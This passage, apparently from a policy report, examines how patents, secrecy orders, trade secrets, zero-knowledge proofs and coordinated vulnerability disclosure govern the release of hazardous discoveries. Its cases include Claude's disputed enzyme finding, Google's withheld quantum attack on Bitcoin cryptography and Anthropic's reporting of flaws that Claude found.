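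| 1 December 2027 | Usual deadline for filing abroad with the benefit of the US date | The same people, plus any foreign patent offices that receive it |
| About 1 June 2028 | Publication at 18 months | Everyone, including the structure, the recipe and the correspondence with the examiner |
| Perhaps 2029 or 2030 | Grant | Everyone, now with the final wording of the rights |
| 1 December 2046 | Expiry | Everyone, and anyone may make the molecule without a licence under this patent |

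The company can still keep the molecule secret by withdrawing the application early enough before publication. An American applicant who doesn't plan to file abroad can ask the office to delay publication until it grants the patent. An applicant whose foreign applications contain less detail than the US one can have the office publish a redacted US version. These options depend on where the applicant files, not on how hazardous the invention is. A drug company that wants patents in many countries gets little from them.

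Patent applications are usually published before the patent office decides whether to grant them, so a company whose application is refused can lose its trade secret without getting a patent.

If the model had designed a protein or a stretch of DNA, the company would also have to submit the sequence in a standard machine-readable file. Public databases copy many of these sequences, so patent offices help supply the kind of data that Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to grade for hazard before release.

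A patent application for an AI-designed molecule reveals much less about the AI than about the molecule. The company can leave out the model, the prompt and the thousands of rejected candidates, as long as a chemist can make and use the molecule without them. However, it can't easily claim everything the model might have proposed by describing a few examples. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court invalidated Amgen's patent claims to a whole class of antibodies, possibly millions of them. Amgen had described 26 and left other scientists to find the rest largely by trial and error. A company that wants to patent a large family of AI-designed molecules may therefore have to disclose much more about them.

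### Secrecy orders

The US government can stop a patent application from becoming public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens applications and shows defence agencies any whose publication might harm national security. If the head of an agency decides that it would, the commissioner for patents must issue a *secrecy order*, according to a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO, 2026). While the order lasts, the office will neither publish the application nor grant a patent.

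PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* explains that a secrecy order lasts a year and that the government can renew it annually. During a war or a declared national emergency, the order can continue without renewal. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary or ask for a permit to show the invention to particular people, which is a form of structured access. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order can lose the right to a patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years.

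Inventors can claim compensation from the agency that asked for a secrecy order, both for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. They can apply only after the patent office tells them it would otherwise grant the patent. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of the amount it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Damage is hard to prove when the product has never been on sale.

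The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a nonprofit that follows government secrecy, published official figures showing 5,784 secrecy orders in effect at the end of September 2017. The government issued 132 new orders that year and cancelled 28. Of the new orders, 39 were "John Doe" orders, which restrict private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in.

The most recent figures come from a less authoritative source, *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript about secrecy orders. It gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 John Doe orders in fiscal 2025. The total in effect is almost as high as the 6,575 wartime orders that the patent office cancelled after 1945, according to the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*.

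IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reported that only about 50 of the 600,000 applications received each year are placed under a secrecy order. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in the total number of orders, which grew by about 760 in roughly eight years and so required an average of at least 95 new orders a year. By either figure, only a tiny share of applications receive orders, and John Doe orders are even rarer.

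It is hard to predict which AI discoveries the government would keep secret. The Federation of American Scientists notes that officials have not released the current criteria, and the latest public screening list dates from 1971. Most of the inventions kept secret seem to have military uses. A former commissioner of patents, quoted by IPWatchdog, said the screening involves only a few dozen of the patent office's roughly 10,000 employees. If AI greatly increases the number of applications, they will have less time for each one.

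The main weakness of secrecy orders is that they depend on somebody applying for a patent. A researcher who only wants to warn people about a danger, as Ekins did, has no reason to apply. US law also lets inventors publish first and file within a year, by which time an order would achieve little. Inventors who want to file abroad need a licence, much as exporters do, unless they have waited six months after filing at home. An order against a private inventor may also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, because it stops publication in advance.

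### Deposits of biological material

Words can't fully describe some inventions. An applicant who has found a useful bacterium in soil may not be able to explain how others could obtain the same one, so patent offices accept a sample instead. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, an applicant can leave one sample with a recognized collection, and every member country will accept that deposit.

Under European rules, anyone may ask for a sample of the material once the office publishes the application, but must promise to use it only for experiments and not to pass it on while the application or patent remains in force. The applicant can also choose a stricter option, often called the *expert solution*. Until the office grants the patent, the collection then gives samples only to an independent expert nominated by the person who asked for them. If the application fails, this restriction lasts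 for 20 years from filing. In the United States, the applicant must accept the removal of all restrictions when the office grants the patent.

The expert solution is closer to Shevlane's idea than Microsoft's toxin scheme is. The expert can test the organism and report the results, so the requester learns about it without receiving it. European patent offices have used this arrangement for decades, which shows that publication and selective access can work together. However, its purpose is commercial, and the expert must be independent of the requester but need not be trained to spot a biological threat.

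The arrangement also depends on the patent's text not being enough to reproduce the organism. A genome designed by AI is text from the start. The team that designed the phages could describe each one completely by writing out its DNA, so a patent application for one would probably need no deposit. After publication, a reader could order the DNA from a supplier without requesting a sample from a collection. The rules therefore restrict access to a bacterium found in soil much better than access to a virus designed on a computer.

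### Naming a human inventor

A patent application must name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested whether the inventor could be a machine. Starting in 2018, he applied in many countries to patent a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The European Patent Office's appeal board rejected DABUS as an inventor in 2021, as did a US appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS, but a higher court reversed the decision. South Africa granted a patent without examining whether the invention qualified for one.

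Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2024 that Thaler had to name a human as the inventor but could add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. That statement keeps the AI's role in the public record, which matters to anyone trying to find out how many discoveries come from AI.

The USPTO's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025), classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas. The inventor is the person who *conceived* the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. Examiners must reject any application that names an AI as an inventor, and they won't accept an earlier filing date from a foreign application that names only an AI as inventor.

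The guidance replaced a February 2024 version, which had assessed people working with AI using the test for joint inventors. That test asks whether each person made a significant contribution, and the office now uses it only when more than one human is involved. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed, and that the office's new leadership mainly wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the new guidance a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella seem more accurate about the law, because both versions rest on the same court decisions. But a change in how examiners treat applications could still matter a great deal to applicants.

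The rule is hard to apply to cases like Anthropic's protein binders, which the models designed from one long prompt. Asking for a binder seems more like stating a goal than having a definite idea of a particular protein. A scientist who later reads and understands the sequence has a definite idea, but she got it from the model. The guidance lets inventors use others' ideas but doesn't make clear how much of the idea can come from an AI.

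The patent office will rarely have to decide whether the people named on an application are the true inventors, because it presumes that they are. A rival is more likely to raise the question years later, when trying to invalidate the patent. The prompts and logs would then be important evidence. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) advises companies to document the human contribution and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials. Companies that follow this advice will have good private records of what the AI did, but the public record will contain little about it.

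### Trade secrets or the public domain

If the law denies patents to inventions that have no human inventor, companies may keep those inventions secret. Tomašev and colleagues gave this as one reason secrecy might spread. A more optimistic view is that such inventions will enter the public domain, where anyone can use them for free.

Whether a company is more likely to patent an invention or keep it secret depends on how easily a competitor can work it out from the product. A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It can last indefinitely, but the owner has no claim against someone who discovers it independently or by taking a product apart. A new catalyst used inside a factory could stay secret for decades, but a drug molecule can't once it is on sale, because chemists can analyse it and regulators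 publish its structure.

Somebody would have to pay to develop the drug before anyone could copy it. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market, and a company might not spend that on something rivals could copy at once. Even without a patent, US regulators give a new chemical drug five years of exclusivity and a new biological drug 12, which limits when they can approve a copy. That protection may be enough for some drugs, but others would stay undeveloped.

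The worry that companies will keep AI inventions as trade secrets is most convincing for manufacturing methods, while the hope that these inventions will enter the public domain is more convincing for products that are cheap to develop and easy to examine. Companies kept many secrets long before AI. When the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed American manufacturers in 1994, the companies rated secrecy as more effective than patents for protecting their inventions. The rule that an inventor must be human can only affect inventions that a company would otherwise have patented, and in most of those cases the company can probably still name a human. For now, the rule seems more likely to make companies play down the AI's role than hide the invention.

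A company that keeps a hazardous process as a trade secret withholds it from the public for commercial reasons, whereas Collaborations Pharmaceuticals withheld its toxic molecules because they were dangerous. The company can license its secret to anyone who pays, subject to laws such as export controls, and doesn't need a safety review first.

Commercial secrecy also wastes work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI system with only public data may propose experiments that a private laboratory has already tried without success. They suggest a market in scientific data with four levels of access: open data, data shared among members, paid queries about company records, and confidential material such as patients' genomes. At the most restricted level, an outside system would send its question to the data's owner and receive only the analysis.

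Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a drug company that sells access to old test results. An AI system uses them to find a patentable treatment, and a contract automatically gives the company a share of the revenue. This would reward companies for sharing failures they now keep to themselves. The hard part is deciding how much one dataset contributed to a discovery, and they expect disputes that a trusted third party would have to settle.

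### AI-generated prior art

Publishing AI results can also stop other people from patenting them. An invention must be new and not obvious compared with the *prior art*, which broadly means everything already available to the public. Anyone with a capable model could publish millions of candidate molecules or crystals, deliberately or not, and a company that later developed one of them might be unable to patent it.

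A prior publication can block a patent even if it doesn't mention what makes the invention valuable. In *Titanium Metals v. Banner* (1985), a US appeals court rejected a claim to a titanium alloy because a graph in an earlier Russian article included a data point for an alloy of that kind. The article didn't mention the corrosion resistance that made the alloy worth patenting. A row in a database of AI-designed alloys could block a patent in the same way.

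A publication blocks a patent claim to a substance only if a skilled reader could have made the substance without undue experimentation. DeepMind published crystal structures without instructions for making them, and many predicted crystals are hard to make. A company that makes one of DeepMind's crystals could argue that the published entry didn't give a skilled reader enough information to make it, with its own failed attempts as evidence. American examiners presume that a publication is adequate, so the company has to prove that it wasn't. Even if that argument fails, the company may be able to patent its method of making the crystal or a new use for it.

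Published lists of structures are more likely to block patents on small molecules than on crystals, because chemists can often work out how to make a small molecule from its structure. A random list is still unlikely to block many patents. Chemists commonly estimate that there are around $10^{60}$ possible small drug-like molecules, so a list of a million covers almost none of them. The risk is greater when similar models are used to search for drugs against the same target, because they may all propose the same promising candidates. Tomašev and colleagues expect such overlap if AI systems come to reason in similar ways.

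AI may also make more inventions obvious. If an ordinary chemist could get a molecule by asking a widely available model, a court might decide that finding it took no inventive step. In 2024, the US patent office asked the public how AI should affect the definition of prior art and the level of skill it expects of an ordinary expert.

People who dislike drug patents may welcome publishing molecules to block patents, since a published molecule stays free for anyone to develop. But the cost problem remains, and mass publication also creates a safety problem, because someone who posts ten million molecules is unlikely to have checked whether any are poisonous.

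### The Genesis Mission's rules on results

The US government also has to decide who will own discoveries made under its Genesis Mission. *Executive Order 14363* (2025) set up the programme and directed the Energy Department to build a computing platform on which AI agents test hypotheses. It also told the department to review the robotic laboratories that could run experiments under an AI's direction.

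The order leaves the question of who owns the results to the energy secretary, who must establish clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization, including for "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". The secretary had 240 days, until July 2026, to review the robotic laboratories and 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate a first version of the platform. The ownership policies have no deadline, and it is unclear whether the department has finished them. The department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025.

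Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and small businesses can usually keep inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a free licence to use them. The act applies to inventions that are or may be patentable, so it arguably doesn't apply if an AI-directed laboratory makes a discovery that no human conceived. The parties would then have to rely on their contract.

In its order, the White House calls for strict vetting of the platform's users and collaborators, and for compliance with classification, privacy and export-control rules. It also wants partnerships to "maximize public benefit", which could conflict with protecting trade secrets. A partner that spends its own money on an experiment will want to keep the result secret, but the taxpayers who funded the machines have a reasonable claim to see it.

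### The dispute over Claude's enzyme system

An unpublished discovery can cause trouble even when nobody is arguing about a patent. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude had searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the copies collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, then narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

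One of the 20 combined a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the combination ART. Nobody knows what it does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work. But it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. He has since stopped using Claude, according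 to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to those transcripts. Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. He said he was not accusing Anthropic of taking his work deliberately and could not prove that it had. He thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction had helped the search more than Anthropic suggested.

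Some evidence supports that explanation. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report divides the work into a search without human intervention and a later phase in which the scientists directed the analysis. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. In the company's favour, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while looking directly at the DNA. The transcripts are good evidence about what happened during the search, but they can't rule out that something in Claude's training made the repeats easier to notice.

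Independent rediscovery would explain all of this without any wrongdoing. Mestre's team could have found the repeats first, and Claude could have found them again in DNA data without learning anything from the team. An outside auditor might be able to test whether Claude had instead drawn on the team's information. The Copenhagen team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", so the auditor could search Claude's training data for that word near descriptions of the enzymes, though only Anthropic can allow such a search. Either result would be informative but not conclusive, and even a match would not prove that the model had used the information.

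Scientists usually give credit to whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic. Patent law would also give Mestre's private drafts little weight, since unpublished work isn't prior art. But American law lets an inventor challenge an applicant if she can show that the applicant got the invention from her. It is unclear how this rule would work if the information had passed through a model's training.

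Anthropic's account of the discovery might weaken any patent application it files. The company has said that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, and the November 2025 guidance does not count a general goal as conception. If Mestre is right that people guided the search more than this, Anthropic could more easily name a human inventor for any tool based on ART.

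The dispute also gives researchers a reason to publish quickly. A researcher who holds back a hazardous finding until a defence exists could lose the credit to a company whose AI finds it in a day. She can protect her claim by running her draft through a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and posting the string. Readers can't work back from the string to the draft. When she publishes, they can check that the draft produces the same string, which shows that it existed when she posted the string. If Mestre's team had done this in 2025, it could now prove what it knew then, though not how Claude found the same thing.

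## Google's proof of an attack it did not publish

Posting a hash of a draft can show that somebody had the draft on a certain date, but not that it is correct. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing team tried a method that can also show correctness. It announced a more efficient way to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin, withheld the details, and published a mathematical proof that it had them. Human researchers did this work, not an AI system, but it tested a way to prove a result without disclosing it.

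Bitcoin relies on *elliptic-curve cryptography*. Each owner has a private key for spending coins and a matching public key. An ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work out the private key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with a method known since 1994. No such machine exists yet, so researchers estimate what the attack would require by counting *qubits*, the machine's units of memory, and *Toffoli gates*, resource-intensive operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The full list of operations is called a *circuit*.

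In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Each of these qubits would consist of hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. The team estimated that either version could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly a 20-fold reduction from earlier estimates.

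### How the proof works

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

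Google couldn't play a game like this with every reader, so it used software that produces a proof anyone can check later. The team wrote a public program that takes a circuit, tests it and reports whether it passed. It ran this program privately on its secret circuits, and the proof software turned the record of each run into a short file. Anyone can use the file to confirm that the program ran properly and that the circuit passed, but the file doesn't reveal the circuit.

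The program tested one step that the attack repeats many times and that makes up most of the attack's computation. For the version with fewer qubits, the proof showed that Google had a circuit for this step with at most 1,175 qubits, an average of at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and at most 17 million operations in total. The circuit gave the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs.

Google couldn't pick easy inputs, because the program generated them from the circuit itself, and any change to the circuit would have produced a different set. The team could have tried many slightly different circuits in the hope of a lucky set, but that would not have rescued a bad design. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of possible inputs would pass every test with a probability of at most

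$$(1-0.01)^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}$$

which is far too small for repeated attempts to help. Rarer errors could get through. A circuit that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time. This matters little, because the attack still usually works if the circuit makes a few mistakes.

### What readers could and could not check

Readers could run the checking software on Google's files and read the public program to see what it tested. They could then use arithmetic from earlier papers to work out the computing resources needed for the whole attack from those needed for the one step.

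Readers could not use the proof to check the estimates of half a million physical qubits and a running time of a few minutes, because these depend on assumptions about future machines that the proof doesn't cover. They also couldn't see how the circuits worked, so they couldn't look for improvements or tell whether the same ideas would reduce the resources needed for other attacks. The statement that Google proved did reveal two general facts about its approach, but Babbush and colleagues thought neither would surprise an expert.

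This type of proof suited the discovery unusually well because Google built its circuits from a restricted set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate, which isn't possible for most large quantum circuits. The team acknowledged that someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could forge such a proof, because the proof itself relies on elliptic curves.

### The forged proof

Within weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof like Google's on ordinary computers. The forgery, published in April, was for a circuit that apparently beat Google's on every measure, with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm exploited bugs in Google's program and had made no scientific advance. The program miscounted the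 resources the firm's circuit needed and accepted operations that no quantum computer could perform.

Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper on 15 April, two days before the firm published its account. The bugs did not affect the scientific claim, because Google's circuits had not relied on them.

An expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but the firm could have made the program report almost any number. A dishonest team could have frightened cryptocurrency owners by claiming a believable 10% improvement, and before the fix nobody could have told its proof from a real one.

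Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust. Readers who once relied on scientific experts now have to rely on programming languages, compilers and the people who write proof software. A bug in one checking program matters less when the circuit is published, because other people can test the circuit with their own programs. The firm also found the bugs only because Google had released its testing program with good instructions, so even this partial secrecy worked better because Google was open about much else.

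### Rediscovery in 63 days

On 1 June, 63 days after Google submitted its paper, the French researcher Schrottenloher published two circuits that need similar resources, along with the code. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) wrote that he was following the field's earlier practice of making results fully reproducible, and declined to discuss Google's reasons for doing otherwise. The table compares the resources needed for the one step that Google's proof covered.

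| Version | Google's published limits | Schrottenloher's circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,192 qubits, 2.4 million gates |
| Fewer gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates | 1,446 qubits, 1.9 million gates |

The new circuits need about 1.5% more qubits and roughly 10% fewer gates. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) points out that Google published upper limits, not its circuits' actual qubit and gate counts, so the real difference in gates may be smaller. But Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement and knows the real figures, congratulated Schrottenloher on lowering the gate count a little.

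Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, said the team had not expected its secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, it had published a closely related technique in a paper on a different subject. Anyone who read the team's earlier papers could work out the secret, and Schrottenloher did. A secret is hard to keep when the same methods are useful for harmless problems, because the discoverer also has to hide the work on those problems.

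The 63 days therefore measure how quickly an expert with good clues could rediscover a result. They may also indicate how much the announcement helped. Gidney had found the improvement about a year before June, and the related paper had been public for months, yet no one seems to have published a matching circuit until Google said it had one. But this is only one case, and Schrottenloher was already a leading researcher on this problem, so he might have found the circuit without the announcement.

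Some people had predicted a quick rediscovery. Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a blog post from the day after Google's announcement, that he had never before seen a new mathematical result announced this way. He doubted that withholding the details would help much, since other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed. One of his readers recalled that in 2017 somebody announced an attack on a conventional cipher without giving the details, and another person worked it out within a week.

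*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest, launched in late May, to reduce the computing resources needed for the same step. More than 100 people took part with the help of AI agents, and in about eight weeks the contest accepted over 400 improvements. By 26 July the best entry's score, which multiplies qubits by gates, was more than 50% below Google's. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the contest used a somewhat easier version of the step and counted resources differently. The contestants also built on published designs, including Schrottenloher's, so they did not rediscover the result from scratch. Long and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the progress would have happened without AI.

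The contest moved quickly because a computer program could score every attempt, using the same kind of test as Google's proof. This is a drawback of proving a secret result: the discoverer has to publish a precise test that the result passes, and people with AI agents can use such a test to search for their own answer.

The two camps overlapped somewhat. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation was an author of both Google's paper and the contest paper, and Gidney reviewed drafts of the contest paper.

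### Google's reasons and Gidney's objections

Google had a reasonable case for proving that it had an attack without publishing it. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that the team had consulted the US government and wanted to warn people without showing attackers what to do. They urged other research teams to do the same. If cryptocurrency owners and developers believed that an attack needed a far larger quantum computer than it does, they might put off switching to quantum-resistant cryptography, and the switch will take years.

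The team also needed people to believe the warning. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on people's confidence in it, so an unsupported claim that somebody can break it could do damage even if it were false. Computer security researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, but here a full fix may never come. Babbush and colleagues note that more than 1.7 million bitcoins are stored in an old format that exposes their public keys. Many of the owners have probably lost their private keys, so they can't move the coins to safety.

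Gidney had originally meant to publish in the normal way and accepted the proof as a compromise after others objected. By June he had changed his mind and wrote, "We should just publish openly." He gave three reasons:

- Secrecy draws attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought a well-publicized secret could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He described the contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper.
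- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. Gidney cited George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework.
- The proof shows whom to coerce. It hides the method but identifies the people who know it, so a violent attacker knows whom to threaten.

The first two are versions of what Bostrom called attention and idea hazards, and the events of 2026 support them. Those events show that the delay lasted 63 days, which is short given that Google's own target for moving its systems to safer cryptography is 2029. They don't show that open publication would have been safer, because an attacker would then have had the circuits on the first day instead of the 63rd. If Google had said nothing, it would have avoided both problems, but nobody would have received the warning.

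The third objection mattered little in March 2026, because no one had a machine that could run the stolen circuits. Gidney argues that it would matter enormously once such machines existed, and that publishing a proof like this would then be idiotic. The method is therefore safest before such machines exist, when it is also least needed.

Withholding the attack may also have little value because attackers would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and a government or company able to build one could surely hire someone as capable as Schrottenloher. Withholding might do more against a criminal who rented time on someone else's machine, but by then the published circuits would be years old.

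Because of the secrecy, one researcher spent time reconstructing what another already knew, and security planners had to trust software that turned out to have bugs. In *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) argues that planners got what they needed only when Schrottenloher published circuits they could inspect. The point is sound, even though Ivezic runs a consulting firm that sells advice on quantum threats.

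When Aaronson first heard of Google's plan, he thought of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. Cryptographers he respected rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favoured publishing. The comparison also fits Google's choice badly, because Google withheld only its method. It published its estimate, which prompted other people to look for the method, whereas Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate secret because it would have shown an enemy that a bomb was practical.

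Gidney seems right about this case. Publishing the circuits would have given attackers a two-month head start on a machine that nobody has, and given defenders a better warning. Not all AI developers have followed Google's example. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company published full technical details of an attack its AI helped find.

### Molecules and materials

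A zero-knowledge proof works only if a computer can decide whether the claim is true. Running a circuit on test inputs shows whether it gives the right answers, but no short computation can show that a molecule is poisonous or that a crystal will form, because those claims depend on laboratory results.

A discoverer could still prove the computed part of a claim. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals might have proved that it held 40,000 different molecules that its software scored above a stated threshold, so readers would not have had to take the number on trust. Microsoft might have proved the central finding of its study, that a given version of a screening program missed a certain share of the redesigned toxins, and reviewers could have checked it without seeing any sequences.

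Neither proof would have shown that the molecules or proteins were dangerous. Similarly, a proof that a secret crystal passed a stability calculation would not show whether anyone could make it. It could even mislead people into treating a mathematically certain statement about a prediction as certainty about the material.

Such proofs also have to cover every step the computer takes, which Trail of Bits says takes a lot of computation. Engineers have made this possible for complex programs, but a large AI model or a detailed physics calculation might still have far too many steps.

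The discoverer could instead ask an independent laboratory to test a sample and report the result. But the laboratory could probably analyse the sample and learn what it was, so this is structured access with one trusted party, as when an independent expert tests a deposited bacterium. Putting the laboratory's signed report inside a zero-knowledge proof could hide some details from the public, but it could not show that the laboratory was honest or had tested the right sample.

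Gidney's objections apply to a secret poison better than the proof does. Announcing the poison would attract attention and reveal that it exists, and the commentary on toxic molecules did lead people to ask Ekins for help with weapons. Coercion would also be a more immediate danger than with Google's attack, because someone who forced another person to reveal the formula would not have to wait for a new kind of computer.

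A withheld molecule would probably take longer to rediscover than a withheld circuit. The contest could accept hundreds of improvements in eight weeks because each attempt needed only a computer to check it. A chemist who knows that a secret molecule exists still has to make candidates and test them, which is slow and, with poisons, dangerous. Withholding a molecule could therefore delay rediscovery by years, compared with two months for the circuit, although the delay will shrink if software becomes good enough at predicting which candidates work.

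## Software flaws and cipher attacks found by Claude

Google's attack was hard to publish safely because the owners of many exposed bitcoins may never be able to protect them. Most software flaws, by contrast, can be repaired, so researchers who find one usually practise *coordinated disclosure*. They tell the people who can repair the flaw, give them a fixed time to do it, and then publish. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, a handbook on the practice, describes the aim as finding and repairing flaws with as little harm as possible. The practice developed when people found a few flaws at a time, but AI models now find thousands.

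Anthropic has run the largest public test of controlling the release of AI discoveries. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives outside security teams its strongest models to look for flaws. Anthropic also scans *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's public figures on repairs cover only the open-source work.

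### The steps of Anthropic's policy

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human security researcher normally confirms each flaw before Anthropic reports it privately to the *maintainer*, the person or company responsible for the software. Anthropic tells the maintainer that an AI found the flaw and suggests a repair where possible. It aims to make the flaw public when the maintainer releases a *patch*, an update that repairs it, or when a deadline passes, whichever comes first. It usually withholds the full technical details for some weeks after the patch to give users time to install it.

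In November 2026 Anthropic shortened most of the time limits, but only for reports it makes from 1 January 2027.

| Time limit | Reports made before 2027 | Reports made from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
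| Referral to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will agree to a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

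If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about how serious a flaw is, the maintainer's view normally prevails, which could affect many deadlines. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for the shorter limits: AI can now help write fixes, and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. Some evidence supports the second reason. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. His employer, the security company VulnCheck, also described a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another firm had found and fixed well before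 Anthropic reported it. These examples leave out any flaws that attackers also found, since attackers would keep quiet about them.

Until the deadline passes, the public sees little more than a hash of each report, which lets readers check later that nobody has altered the report. The hashes are weaker evidence of when Anthropic found a flaw, because the dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared (Anthropic, 2026). By contrast, Google's Project Zero team has named the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw since July 2025, while keeping its 90-day deadline, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

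Glasswing's partners at first had to keep what they found inside the programme. Some had asked for this restriction because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Lawmakers and others objected that it could disadvantage smaller organizations. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would let partners share their findings with outsiders, including maintainers and the public, if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

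### More reports than repairs

By 2 November 2026, the date of the latest figures, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It knew that maintainers had patched 629 of these flaws, about 12%.

Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. As of 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been disclosed and 97 patched. By November, the share patched had doubled, but the number unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent them nothing more.

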